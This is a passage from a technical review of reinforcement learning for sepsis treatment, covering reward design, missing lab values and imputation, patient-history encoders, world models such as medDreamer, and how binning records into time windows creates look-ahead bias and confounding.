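Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so inferring a reward from clinicians' decisions requires further assumptions. The standard assumption is that clinicians act almost optimally. Tan and colleagues point out that this often fails, because skill and hospital protocols vary. It is also hard to reconcile with the research's aim of improving on clinicians' decisions.

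Tan and colleagues derived the goal from clinicians' discharge summaries. A language model used each summary to rate the course of the patient's illness from 1 (death after a rapid, possibly avoidable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On 150 summaries, it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A second model then learned a reward for each state and action, so that the rewards added up to a higher total for patients with better ratings.

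They compared the new reward with three standard ones by correlating each patient's total reward with the number of days, out of the first seven, that the patient spent alive without organ support. The correlation was 0.48 for the new reward, 0.38 for survival alone and 0.30 for a SOFA and lactate reward of the 2017 type. The reward with SOFA and lactate terms, which are meant to capture organ failure, thus tracked this measure less closely than survival alone. Survival alone naturally had the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.64 against −0.57 for the new reward.

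The new reward also rated high doses lower in patients with low SOFA scores, which could be sound medicine. But a patient with a low score who gets a lot of norepinephrine is probably sicker than the score shows, and has a worse discharge summary as a result. A reward learned from such summaries can therefore penalise the drug for the effects of the illness.

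## Missing measurements and the patient's hidden state

The AI Clinician's state has 48 numbers for every four-hour window, but hardly any patient has all 48 measured that often. Researchers fill in the missing values before training, and how they do it affects what the algorithm learns. Even a complete set of 48 leaves out a lot, such as whether blood pressure is rising or falling.

### Why values are missing

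A bedside monitor records heart rate and blood pressure automatically, but a lactate test happens only if somebody orders it. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2019) describes two sources of gaps in the record. Some gaps come from cutting the record into windows, since a test done once a day leaves five of every six four-hour windows empty. These gaps still carry information, because doctors test sicker patients more often. Other gaps arise because doctors order certain tests only when they suspect a particular problem, so a missing result suggests that nobody suspected it. The paper cites a study of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86 percent of them, the presence of the test in a patient's record, whatever the result, was associated with the odds of survival.

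Sicker patients tend to have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A study that drops patients with too little data, as *medR* did when more than 60 percent was missing, may therefore end up with a sicker group than intended.

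The harm from missing values depends on why they are missing. Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops some tubes. They are *missing at random* if other recorded data fully explain the gaps, as they would if doctors ordered lactate tests based only on recorded blood pressure. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps still depend on the missing values after accounting for everything in the record. For example, a doctor may notice mottled skin, write nothing down, and order a lactate test because the result will probably be high.

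Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded vital signs. Forty have a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and sixty have 1.5, so the true average is 2.5. The first group looks worse to doctors, who test 90 percent of it but only 30 percent of the second. The average of the 54 results is then 3.2. Any method that fills in the 46 missing values from these results will make the untested patients look sicker than they are, and no one could detect the mistake from the record.

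Rewards can be missing in the same way. A reward for falling lactate requires two lactate results, and doctors may stop testing once a patient improves. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use the patient's next state to recover such rewards. They learn a function of the state, treatment and next state whose average equals the reward, using the steps where the reward is known, then apply it where the reward is missing. This works only if the next state is unrelated to whether the reward was recorded, given the state, treatment and reward. They also assume that clinicians' treatment choices didn't depend on whether the last reward was recorded. That is doubtful in intensive care, where the same doctors order the tests and choose the doses.

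### Filling in a lactate at 10:00

The hypothetical woman with septic shock had a lactate of 4.1 at 22:15. Suppose it was 3.0 at 02:00 and 5.2 at 14:00, with no test in between. The algorithm needs a value for 10:00. The table shows the value each of the usual methods gives (the numbers for similar patients and for the prediction model are invented).

| Method | What the learner sees at 10:00 | Problem |
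|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | 3.0 | Looks like a new result |
| Take the nearest value in time | 5.2 | Comes from four hours in the future |
| Draw a line between the two tests | 4.5 | Also uses the future result |
| Average similar patients who were tested | 3.8 | Doctors were probably more worried about those patients |
| Predict from her other measurements | 3.3 | Hides how uncertain the prediction is |
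| Carry forward and add a missingness flag | 3.0, not measured in this window | Doesn't show how old the value is |
| Carry forward and add the time since the test | 3.0, eight hours old | The meaning of the delay depends on the hospital |

The values of 5.2 and 4.5 are the most dangerous because they give the algorithm information at 10:00 about the woman's decline by 14:00, which no doctor could have known. This makes the algorithm look better in testing than it can be at the bedside. "Nearest-neighbour" filling can mean using either the nearest value in time or values from the most similar patients, and only the first necessarily risks this leak.

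Many sepsis studies combine methods for filling in missing values. The AI Clinician's data preparation carries each value forward for a limited time that depends on the measurement, then uses a nearest-neighbour method to fill whatever is still missing. If the limit for lactate were six hours, an estimate would replace the woman's reading of 3.0 at 08:00, and the lactate value given to the algorithm would change without a new test.

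A flag adds only one number per measurement. Fleming and colleagues tested flags on 8,983 intensive-care patients at Stanford who were receiving the anti-clotting drug heparin. Doctors adjust its dose by a clotting time called aPTT. The median change in aPTT from the measurement before to the measurement after was 27 seconds when doctors had not ordered a related clotting test alongside it, and 35 seconds when they had. A missing test was thus a sign of a more stable patient. Policies trained with flags scored slightly better on all four estimates of their value, such as −2.05 against −2.16 on one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The four methods also gave values from about −0.5 to −3.7 for the same policy, so the estimates varied far more between methods than they did with the addition of flags.

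*Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost* (2020) replaces the yes-or-no flag with a counter for the age of each carried-forward value. This is an improvement in the woman's case, because a lactate of 3.0 from ten minutes ago needs attention, whereas one that doctors haven't rechecked for eight hours usually belongs to a patient who seemed to be recovering. But her doctors may have been wrong about her recovery, and the algorithm would then learn the same mistake.

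### Why one row of measurements is not enough

Two patients can have the same row of data at 10:00, with a mean arterial pressure of 66 and a lactate of 3.0, even though one has improved steadily overnight and the other was well at 06:00 and is getting worse quickly. A policy that uses only that row has to treat them alike. The Markov assumption fails here because each patient's history still helps to predict what happens next.

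A *partially observable* Markov decision process separates the patient's true state, which nobody sees, from the *observation*, the measurements that the state gives rise to. The policy must then work from the history: every observation and treatment so far. Histories grow with every step, so researchers compress them with an encoder, usually a recurrent neural network. It keeps a list of numbers, z, and updates it at each step from the old list, the last treatment and the new observation:

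z = f(previous z, last treatment, new observation)

The most common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), uses learned "gates" to control how much of the old list to keep. After the woman's second litre of fluid, z can still reflect the first. This matters because Lu and colleagues found that networks recommend much higher doses when past treatments aren't included in their input. But an encoder can't recover information that was never recorded, such as the mottled skin.

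For z to replace the history H without any loss, it has to meet two conditions for every treatment a:

- E[r | H, a] = E[r | z, a]
- P(z′ | H, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

The first requires the summary to predict the reward as well as the full history does, and the second requires the same for the next summary, z′. If both hold only within a small tolerance, z is an *approximate information state*. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines a version without probabilities, which requires the set of all costs and next summaries that could follow a given history to lie within a distance ε of the set that could follow its summary. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound on how much worse a policy computed from such a summary can perform than the best policy.

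Sepsis researchers use the idea, but largely without the guarantee. They train the encoder to predict the next measurements and hope that a summary good enough for this is also good enough for choosing treatments. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), for example, explicitly leaves the reward out of this training. A summary trained this way could predict tomorrow's sodium very well but discard a weak sign that the patient is going to die.

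### Comparing encoders

Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, made the first careful comparison of encoders for sepsis. They used data from 19,418 patients in MIMIC-III, with 33 measurements and the usual 25 treatments. Six encoders processed the patient's history, and the seventh, a plain autoencoder, received only the current observation and the last treatment. The task for each was to predict the measurements in the next four-hour window.

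The history helped only slightly. The plain autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.480, compared with 0.466 for a basic recurrent network and 0.468 for the approximate information state encoder. Killian and colleagues had scaled each measurement to a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, and even the best encoders left almost half of the variation unexplained. Some of the "next measurements" were also just copies of the previous ones, because the data had already been binned and filled in. Summaries of more than 64 numbers did no better, but adding age, sex and other background information generally helped.

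They then trained a policy on each encoder's summaries and compared the policies with weighted importance sampling (WIS), which reweights past patients by how well their care matches the new policy. This ranked the encoders differently than prediction error had. The encoder with the lowest prediction error, at 0.465, led to a worse policy than the plain autoencoder did. The neural controlled differential equation (CDE), whose error of 0.489 was the second highest, led to by far the best policy. Either low prediction error is a poor guide to which summaries are useful for treatment, or WIS is too unreliable to rank the policies.

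A CDE lets the summary change smoothly between measurements. Killian and colleagues' version first fits a smooth curve through each patient's measurements. When a curve is fitted to a whole record, its path leading up to each measurement depends partly on later ones, so the CDE may have had a little information from the future. The researchers rejected a different encoder, the latent ODE, because it leaked future information in a similar way. The CDE's mediocre predictions suggest that any leak was small.

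Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the CDE's success also depends on when training stops. If training goes on too long, the numerical solver becomes unstable and errors rise on both the training and validation patients, whereas in ordinary overfitting they rise only on the validation patients. Policies built on a stable encoder had a WIS value above 0.9, and those built on an unstable one had a value near 0. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, so a value of 0.9 corresponds to 5 percent mortality. Under the clinicians' care, 9.2 percent of patients died, which gives a value of about 0.82. Gao chose the encoder's settings by their WIS value, which probably makes the winning value too high. Killian and colleagues had seen no benefit from pushing the summaries to correlate with severity scores such as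 SOFA, but Gao did once training was stable.

Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, encode the patient's history as a graph, with a node for each time step and treatments on the links between them. Their better version outperformed the plain autoencoder but only roughly matched recurrent encoding. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, keep the GRU and train it to reconstruct the current observation and predict a probability distribution for the next one.

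*ClinSDT* (2026) uses a transformer, a network that can use information from every earlier step directly. Its policy is also given a target for how much the patient's severity score should improve. In testing, that target comes from how much the held-out patient actually improved, so the policy receives information about the outcome that would not be available at the bedside.

### MedDreamer

The encoders above summarise what has already happened to the patient. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) also train a network, called a *world model*, to predict how a patient would respond to treatments that clinicians didn't give. They can then train a policy on simulated patients. For sepsis, they used 21,233 patients from MIMIC-IV, with 40 measurements, the usual 25 treatments and a reward based on SOFA, lactate and survival.

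MedDreamer's encoder takes in the time since each measurement was last observed as well as the values. If lactate was missing at the previous step, its clock keeps running, and if it was observed, the clock restarts. The encoder turns each value and each time gap into a short list of numbers and then combines the measurements in pairs, using the formula

½ × [(sum of the entries)² − (sum of their squares)]

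For two entries x and y, the expression ½ × [(x + y)² − x² − y²] equals xy. With 40 measurements, the same method gives the sum of all 780 pairwise products without computing each one. The encoder can therefore respond to combinations, such as several laboratory tests that are all out of date. Training leaves missing values out of the reconstruction error, so the network isn't rewarded for reproducing filled-in numbers.

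The model still works in discrete time steps. Xu and colleagues don't state how long a step lasts, but they train on 50-step sequences from 72-hour records, which suggests steps much shorter than four hours. Real steps include the recorded time gaps, but imagined steps have none because the model predicts the next hidden state only from the current one and the treatment. A dose in an imagined step therefore has no definite duration. Methods with variable decision intervals try to address this problem.

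Training begins with the world model. One part of the model infers the patient's hidden state using the new observation, and another predicts it without that observation. Training makes the two estimates more similar until the second part can be used alone. Other parts predict the reward, whether the stay continues, and what the measurements would be.

The policy then learns in two phases. In the first, the model encodes 50 real steps with the clinicians' treatments and simulates 10 more, in which the policy chooses the treatments. In the second, the model simulates 15 steps from each starting state, and the policy learns only from these. In both phases, a second network called the critic estimates the expected reward, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat treatments that led to more reward than the critic estimated.

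Xu and colleagues estimate sepsis mortality at 14.25 percent under medDreamer's policy, compared with 23.44 percent under clinicians' care. The difference is 9.19 percentage points, but their introduction gives it as 11.19. The 14.25 percent estimate is also below the lower bound of its 95 percent confidence interval, 14.6 percent. For mechanical ventilation, the other task they studied, estimated mortality fell from 18.27 to 12.44 percent. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports relative reductions of 20.9 percent for sepsis and 16.0 percent for ventilation, about half the 39 and 32 percent that these figures imply.

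How Xu and colleagues obtained these numbers matters more than the inconsistency between them. They measure how mortality among real patients varies with expected reward, then use that relationship to convert the expected reward of the policy's treatments into a mortality estimate. But the expected reward comes from a learned model, and if that model overestimates the reward of some treatment, the policy will learn to use it and the evaluation will then rate that treatment highly. The estimates from importance sampling are mixed. medDreamer scored 9.25 on WIS, below three simpler methods that scored between 10.1 and 10.4, but it scored highest on two variants that weight each step separately.

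Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the special encoder with nearest-neighbour filling, one of those step-by-step scores fell from 0.27 to 0.20. This is the best evidence in the paper that handling missing values properly helps. Leaving out the first training phase left the score at 0.27, even though that phase was supposed to keep the policy close to real clinical practice. Either the phase isn't needed or the score doesn't reflect its effect.

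### When the learned patient model is wrong

Each prediction in an imagined course builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. If every step has a 5 percent chance of putting the patient in an unrealistic state, 54 percent of 15-step courses will include at least one such error. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Medical world models* that long simulations can become unreliable for this reason. In medDreamer's tests, the score was highest with 10 imagined steps in the first phase and lower with 30 or 50.

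The policy also tends to favor treatments the model overrates, because it picks whichever one the model predicts will go best. If all 25 treatments are equally good, and the model's predictions of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking treatment will seem, on average, about 2 points better than it is. Simulating more data doesn't help, because it all comes from the same model.

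Sepsis patients who get little fluid are often less ill, so a model trained on their records may wrongly predict that withholding fluid makes people better. MedDreamer's policy recommends very little fluid, which Xu and colleagues present as "a new perspective". They may be right, but a model that had mistaken the effect of milder illness for a benefit of restricting fluid would give the same advice. They also show that medDreamer can reproduce recorded blood pressures even when many values are missing. This tests how well it describes patients under the treatments they received, but the policy relies on its predictions for treatments they didn't receive.

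Newer systems also use such models when choosing a dose. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, a language model proposes several combinations of fluid and vasopressor, gets a simulated response to each, and then chooses a dose. It outperformed the other methods in the study on MIMIC-IV records. A doctor could inspect the simulated responses, which is an advantage over a recommendation alone, but a wrong simulation may make a bad dose look justified.

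### When another hospital tests differently

Suppose a policy was trained on records in which doctors repeated a lactate test mainly when they were worried. If a new hospital repeats the test every four hours in all septic patients, the policy may rate patients who are doing well as sicker than they are, and may recommend more norepinephrine. At a hospital that rarely repeats the test because its laboratory is slow or expensive, the policy may treat an eight-hour gap as a sign of recovery.

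Testing habits also change over time within a hospital. Since 2015, the American quality measure SEP-1 has required hospitals to repeat a lactate test within six hours if the first result is high. The records in MIMIC-III all predate this rule, so a repeat test in them reflects a doctor's judgement more than it would today. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists changes in practice among the reasons sepsis programs lose accuracy.

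Researchers can check for this dependence before anyone uses the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* criticises an earlier sepsis study for not examining whether its learned states were correlated with measurement times. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions. A simple check for a dosing policy is to delete some of the lactate results that differ little from the previous result and see whether the recommended doses change. If they change a lot, the policy is responding to the doctors' testing habits as well as to the patient.

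Leaving out the flags and time gaps doesn't solve the problem, because the policy would then treat every carried-forward value as current, however old it is. A carried-forward lactate is on average two hours old in a hospital that tests every four hours, and six hours old in one that tests every twelve.

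## Cutting the record into time steps

Most reinforcement learning programs require one state and one action per time step, with all steps equally long. A hospital log may have five entries in ten minutes and then none for two hours. Researchers therefore cut each record into windows of equal length and summarise each window's measurements and treatments in one row, which they call *binning*. They do this before filling in missing values such as lactate, because they need to know which window a value is missing from. They have to choose the window length and the *alignment*, meaning which window's measurements go with which window's treatments. A poor choice of either can make a drug look like the cause of the problem that doctors gave it to treat.

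### How four hours became the custom

Raghu and colleagues used four-hour windows in 2017. When a window held several readings of a variable, they recorded the mean or the sum, whichever was appropriate. The AI Clinician used the same length a year later, and most later work copied it. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour windows, two used only one-hour windows, and one used both.

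Binning is just as common in other areas of medicine. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from health records, and 43 of them had resampled the data to regular intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one, on the blood thinner warfarin, modelled the irregular timing. The intervals ranged from ten minutes to six months. In the paper's list of studies, 16 used four hours, more than any other length, and 13 of those were about sepsis.

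Long windows are practical because laboratories report most results a few times a day at best, so hourly rows would mostly contain copies of old values. Regular steps also fit standard algorithms without modification. Lu and colleagues explained that shorter windows would be better with unlimited data, because each state would describe the patient closer to the moment of decision and the policy could respond faster. They added that this extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable when data are limited. They considered both one hour and four hours defensible, but noted that doctors treat sepsis on a finer scale than four hours.

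Binning discards the order of events within a window. Each window's row holds an average blood pressure and a maximum dose, but not whether the pressure changed before or after the dose did.

### When the average already contains the drug's effect

A hypothetical man with sepsis isn't yet on a vasopressor. His blood pressure stays at about 70 mm Hg all evening, then drops.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
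| 00:30 | Mean arterial pressure 55 mm Hg |
| 00:40 | Norepinephrine started |
| 01:30 | Mean arterial pressure 70 mm Hg |
| 03:00 | Mean arterial pressure 72 mm Hg |

All four events fall in the window from 00:00 to 04:00. The three pressures average (55 + 70 + 72) / 3, or about 66. Weighting each reading by how long it lasted gives almost the same number. Researchers commonly pair this average with the treatment in the same window, so the row describes a patient with a pressure of 66 who received norepinephrine.

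The average doesn't describe the patient the doctor saw when deciding to give the drug. At 00:40 the pressure was 55, and it reached 70 only after the drug, perhaps because of it. The state therefore includes information from after the decision, an error called *look-ahead bias*. Filling in a missing lactate with a later result causes a similar leak, but here every number in the average is a real measurement.

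Jeter, Josef and colleagues raised this problem in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), soon after the AI Clinician appeared. They pointed out that a patient's blood pressure can drop sharply and recover on vasopressors within one four-hour window, and that a program could conclude from the summary that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors. Frost and colleagues cite later research showing that summarising measurements and treatments over the same window creates a significant risk of this bias.

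The harm includes more than some unnecessary vasopressor use at normal pressures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 similar patients have a blood pressure of 55 early in a window, and doctors give norepinephrine to 100 of them.

- Of the 100 treated patients, 70 respond, so their average for the window is 66, and 63 of them survive. The other 30 don't respond. Their average is 56, and 15 of them survive.
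- The 100 untreated patients also average 56, and 65 of them survive.

The drug helps, since 78 of the treated patients survive, compared with 65 of the untreated ones. But a learner trained on the binned data compares patients with the same average pressure. At 56, half of the treated patients survive, compared with 65 percent of the untreated ones, so it learns to withhold norepinephrine at that pressure. The patients in whom the drug worked are missing from that group because it raised their average pressure to 66. At 66, 90 percent of the treated patients survive, so the drug looks very effective for patients who no longer need more of it.

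When a doctor at the bedside enters a blood pressure of 55, the program recommends against the drug. Training it on more records of the same kind would only strengthen that recommendation.

### Pairing measurements with the next window's treatment

The recommended fix, according to Frost and colleagues, is to pair each window's measurements with the treatment given in the *next* window. Sun and Tang build their data this way. Each state summarises everything up to the end of one window, and the action is the treatment clinicians gave in the following window, so the state can't include anything from after that treatment began.

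On the man's timeline, the repair works as intended but creates a different problem. The norepinephrine belongs to the window from 00:00 to 04:00, so the learner pairs it with the measurements from 20:00 to 00:00, when his pressure was about 70. The next state has a pressure of 66. It now looks as if a doctor gave norepinephrine to a man with normal pressure and his pressure then fell, when in fact the doctor gave the drug because his pressure had fallen to 55.

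This can make a helpful drug look harmful, as the invented patients show. Suppose all 200 had a pressure of about 70 in the previous window. Another 800 patients also started at about 70, but their pressure stayed normal and they never got the drug. Of these, 760 survived. The learner compares everyone who started at 70, and finds that 78 percent survived with norepinephrine and 92 percent (825 out of 900) survived without it. The drug appears to lower survival by 14 percentage points, even though it raised survival by 13 points among the patients whose pressure fell.

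After the repair, these rows contain exactly the information available to a program that gives advice at midnight and not again until 04:00. This is a real improvement over a state that includes future measurements. But the doctors in the record made their decision at 00:40, because of a reading from 00:30 that is missing from the midnight state. Other measurements from before midnight, such as a rising heart rate, might partly predict the fall and so reduce the error, but they are unlikely to remove it.

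This is confounding, in which something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Schulam and Saria (2018) were the first to describe binning as a source of confounding, in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*. They argue that to learn what a treatment does from past records, a model needs all the information that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Clinicians respond to particular values at particular times. Averaging discards those values and times, so even if the original record contained everything the clinicians used, the binned one may not.

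Schulam and Saria tested this on a simulated system that behaves like a weight on a spring, with some random motion. The program recorded the weight's position only about one time in five, to imitate irregular measurements. Actions pushed the weight, and a setting controlled how strongly the choice of action depended on recent positions. The setting ranged from random actions to actions that were much more likely when recent positions were low, just as doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low. They then averaged the observations over windows of 1, 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the effect of the push.

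When the actions were random, the estimated effect was correct at every window length. The more the actions depended on recent positions, the worse the long windows did, and with windows of 20 and 25 steps the estimated effect had the wrong sign. A model in continuous time, which used each observation at its actual time, had no such bias. The test was easy on all the models because they were given everything about the system except the effect of the action. Schulam and Saria also averaged only the observations, so the exact timing of every action was kept, whereas a sepsis program with four-hour windows usually loses the timing of the doses as well as the observations.

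Frost and colleagues have since measured how often this kind of reversal could occur in real intensive-care records. They studied insulin because doctors adjust it in response to a single measurement, blood glucose. In the records of 12,238 patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, they looked for insulin changes within four hours after a high or low glucose level. In 39,342 cases, a level above 10.0 mmol/L preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In 2,049 cases, a level below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

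Over 70 percent of these pairs fell within a single window, even with one-hour windows, and the share rose with longer windows. The recommended alignment reverses the order of each such pair, because it puts the measurement that prompted the dose change into the state after the change. Pairing each state with the action from the same window would keep the glucose reading and the insulin change together, but the average could then include glucose readings taken after the change.

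A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. If a doctor reacts after 14 minutes and the window boundaries fall at arbitrary times, the chance that a boundary separates the reading from the reaction is 23 percent (14/60) for one-hour windows and 6 percent (14/240) for four-hour windows. The man's doctor reacted within ten minutes, so the reading and the drug would fall in the same window 83 percent of the time with one-hour windows and 96 percent with four-hour ones. Shortening the windows to an hour leaves most of the problem in place. To avoid it reliably, the windows would have to be shorter than the doctor's reaction time.

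Binning the insulin records also hid abnormal glucose levels. A dangerously low level and a high one in the same window can average to a normal value, and Frost and colleagues found that averaging hid a significant number of both kinds of episode. Windows also often contained two or more changes in the insulin rate, which appear as one decision in the binned record.

Lu and colleagues use a less common alignment, which avoids both errors on the man's timeline. They end a window at the moment of treatment and move any later measurements into the next window. The table compares the three alignments, assuming for the last one that the window opens at midnight.

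| Alignment | Pressure paired with starting norepinephrine | Next pressure | What the row suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 66 | Depends on 04:00 to 08:00 | Doctors treat patients whose pressure is already adequate |
| Next window's treatment | 70 | 66 | The drug lowers pressure |
| Window ends at the treatment | 55 | 71 | Pressure was low, and the drug raised it |

Only the last row gives the right order of events, but its method has other problems. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe, a window that ends at a treatment still reaches back for its full length. This matters little with one-hour windows, but a four-hour window ending at 00:40 would start at 20:40 and consist mostly of readings near 70, so the average would again hide the fall. Using the latest reading instead of the average would solve this. A nurse may also change an infusion several times in an hour,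 so someone has to decide which change ends the window. The steps also differ in length, so an algorithm that treats them as equal will misjudge how fast things happen.

### A simulated trial in diabetes

None of this shows how much worse the resulting policies are, and researchers can't determine that from old records. Frost and colleagues instead ran a trial on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes.

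The study used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems. This version had 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The study used 18 for training, 6 for adjusting the programs and 6 for the final test. Each simulated episode lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose became extremely low or high. The program received the glucose level, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten, and set a new insulin rate.

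The simulator advances in steps of ten minutes. Frost and colleagues made the time between decisions random, anywhere from ten minutes to two hours. They then needed a clinician, so they trained a program by trial and error in the simulator and kept a version that had reached about 70 to 80 percent of its best performance. Its treatment was competent, with room for improvement. Its decisions produced a record of 10 million steps, which Frost and colleagues prepared in four ways:

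- with the real times between decisions
- with a separate decision every ten minutes, so that an hour on one dose became six decisions to give that dose
- in two-hour windows
- in four-hour windows

For the binned versions, they paired each window's measurements with the next window's treatment. They trained three algorithms on each version, one that imitates the recorded treatment and two designed to improve on it while staying close to it. They trained each combination 50 times from different random starting points. The runs that used the real times relied on semi-Markov learning, which includes the time between decisions in the calculation.

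The two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions clearly did so when trained with the real times. They did worse with a decision every ten minutes, and worse still as the windows lengthened to two hours and then four. No policy trained on resampled data beat the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from, except for a modest gain by one algorithm with ten-minute decisions. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60 percent lower than policies trained on the original record.

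The weak results with ten-minute decisions are surprising, because that version kept all the measurements in the correct order. The results were weak even when the simulator let the program decide every ten minutes, so they can't be explained only by less frequent decisions, which may leave a dose meant for ten minutes running for two hours. Frost and colleagues suspect that small mistakes accumulate, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, and each could bring the patient into a condition that the records don't cover.

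They then estimated each policy's value from the records alone, as sepsis researchers have to. They used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a model of a policy's value to recorded steps. With the real times or ten-minute decisions, the estimates were reasonably close to what the policies achieved in the simulator. For policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times too high.

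This is the most worrying result of the trial, because the estimates came from records binned in the same way as the training data, so the evaluation had the same error it should have detected. For the invented patients at 56, an evaluation that used the same averages would show 65 percent survival without norepinephrine and 50 percent with it, and would favor withholding the drug. Testing on different patients doesn't help if their records were prepared the same way. Of the 50 studies in the review, 45 relied entirely on this kind of retrospective evaluation.

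The reversal itself very probably applies to sepsis too. Doctors adjust both norepinephrine and insulin in response to a measurement, often within minutes, and the count of reversed pairs came from real patients at the hospital whose records most sepsis research uses. Norepinephrine also works faster than insulin. Jeter and colleagues describe its effect as nearly instantaneous, so blood pressure can fall and recover within one window more easily than glucose can.

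The loss may be larger or smaller for sepsis, and nobody has run the equivalent trial to find out. A diabetes program has only a few numbers to work with, so blurring one of them is a large loss, as Frost and colleagues acknowledge. A sepsis program has 40 or more, and some may partly make up for an averaged blood pressure. The simulated clinician's decisions also came at random times, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Those decisions averaged 65 minutes apart, so a four-hour window contained nearly four of them, probably more than for many sepsis patients on a steady infusion. And the simulator scored glucose throughout each episode, while many sepsis programs get their only reward at the end, which could make poor timing more or less harmful.

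Frost and colleagues also tested only one alignment. Their trial shows that binning can do serious harm even after the recommended repair, but it doesn't show whether pairing within the same window would have been better or worse. I expect that depends on the drug and on how quickly doctors react.

### Shorter and longer steps

Shorter windows should reduce any distortion from binning, but Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020), in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*, describe a trade-off between bias and variance. Wide windows introduce bias because they can hide what influenced the treatment. Narrow windows split each record into a longer sequence of decisions, and methods that reweight past patients, such as weighted importance sampling (WIS), become less precise as the sequence grows, in the worst case exponentially.

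Shorter time steps can greatly reduce precision, because the policy agrees with the doctors throughout for fewer patients. Suppose a policy agrees with the doctors at 90 percent of steps, independently each time. Over 72 hours, it would agree at every step for 15 percent of patients with 18 four-hour steps, but for only 0.05 percent, or one patient in 2,000, with 72 one-hour steps. The real loss is smaller because an infusion that is running at noon is usually still running at one, so agreement at each step is higher when the steps are short.

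Adams and colleagues wanted to compare giving antibiotics within an hour of admission with giving none for the first 13 hours, using records of 9,523 emergency patients with sepsis. A four-hour window is too coarse for this comparison because it can't distinguish a patient treated after 30 minutes from one treated after three hours. Starting antibiotics is a simpler decision than adjusting norepinephrine, because each patient either has or hasn't started, and in their analysis no patient returns to being untreated.

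The length of the step also changes the program's recommendations. When Lu and colleagues switched from one-hour to four-hour windows, their program recommended a vasopressor 40 percent more often and fluid on its own 34 percent less often. When they repeated the comparison with a different network for summarising the patient's history, the longer windows increased the use of fluid by 20 percent and more than doubled recommendations of the highest fluid dose. The direction of the change depended on the choice of network, which has no medical meaning, so we can't infer from it whether patients need more vasopressor or more fluid. Look-ahead bias is an unlikely explanation, because Lu and colleagues had already moved measurements made after a treatment out of that treatment's window.

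Shorter steps don't guarantee sensible advice either. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with one-hour windows, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors (though Sun and Tang list this as a four-hour study). In the example Jeter and colleagues published, the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of a 15-hour period, and the program recommended no treatment.

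Sun and Tang made the most careful comparison for sepsis. They trained policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and kept as much else as possible the same. They describe it as the first systematic comparison, although a 2023 study in Frost and colleagues' list had also tried several lengths. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9 percent of which ended in death. Each record covered up to 80 hours, or 80 steps at the shortest length and 10 at the longest. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step, so the highest level always meant at least 500 mL per hour. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is roughly the percentage of patients who would survive under it. The clinicians' policy had a value of 94.09.

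A one-hour policy and a four-hour policy normally need different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on records cut at all four lengths. When the policy's step was longer than the data's, they repeated its action, so a four-hour policy that chose fluid level 2 counted as choosing level 2 in each of the four hours. When the policy's step was shorter, the data lacked some of the states it needed. Four-hour data, for example, don't contain the states a one-hour policy would need for its second, third and fourth decisions. Sun and Tang assumed that the policy would repeat its first action, then added up the fluid and took the highest vasopressor level. This makes the comparison possible, but it prevents the one-hour policy from changing the treatment every hour, which is the main reason to use one.

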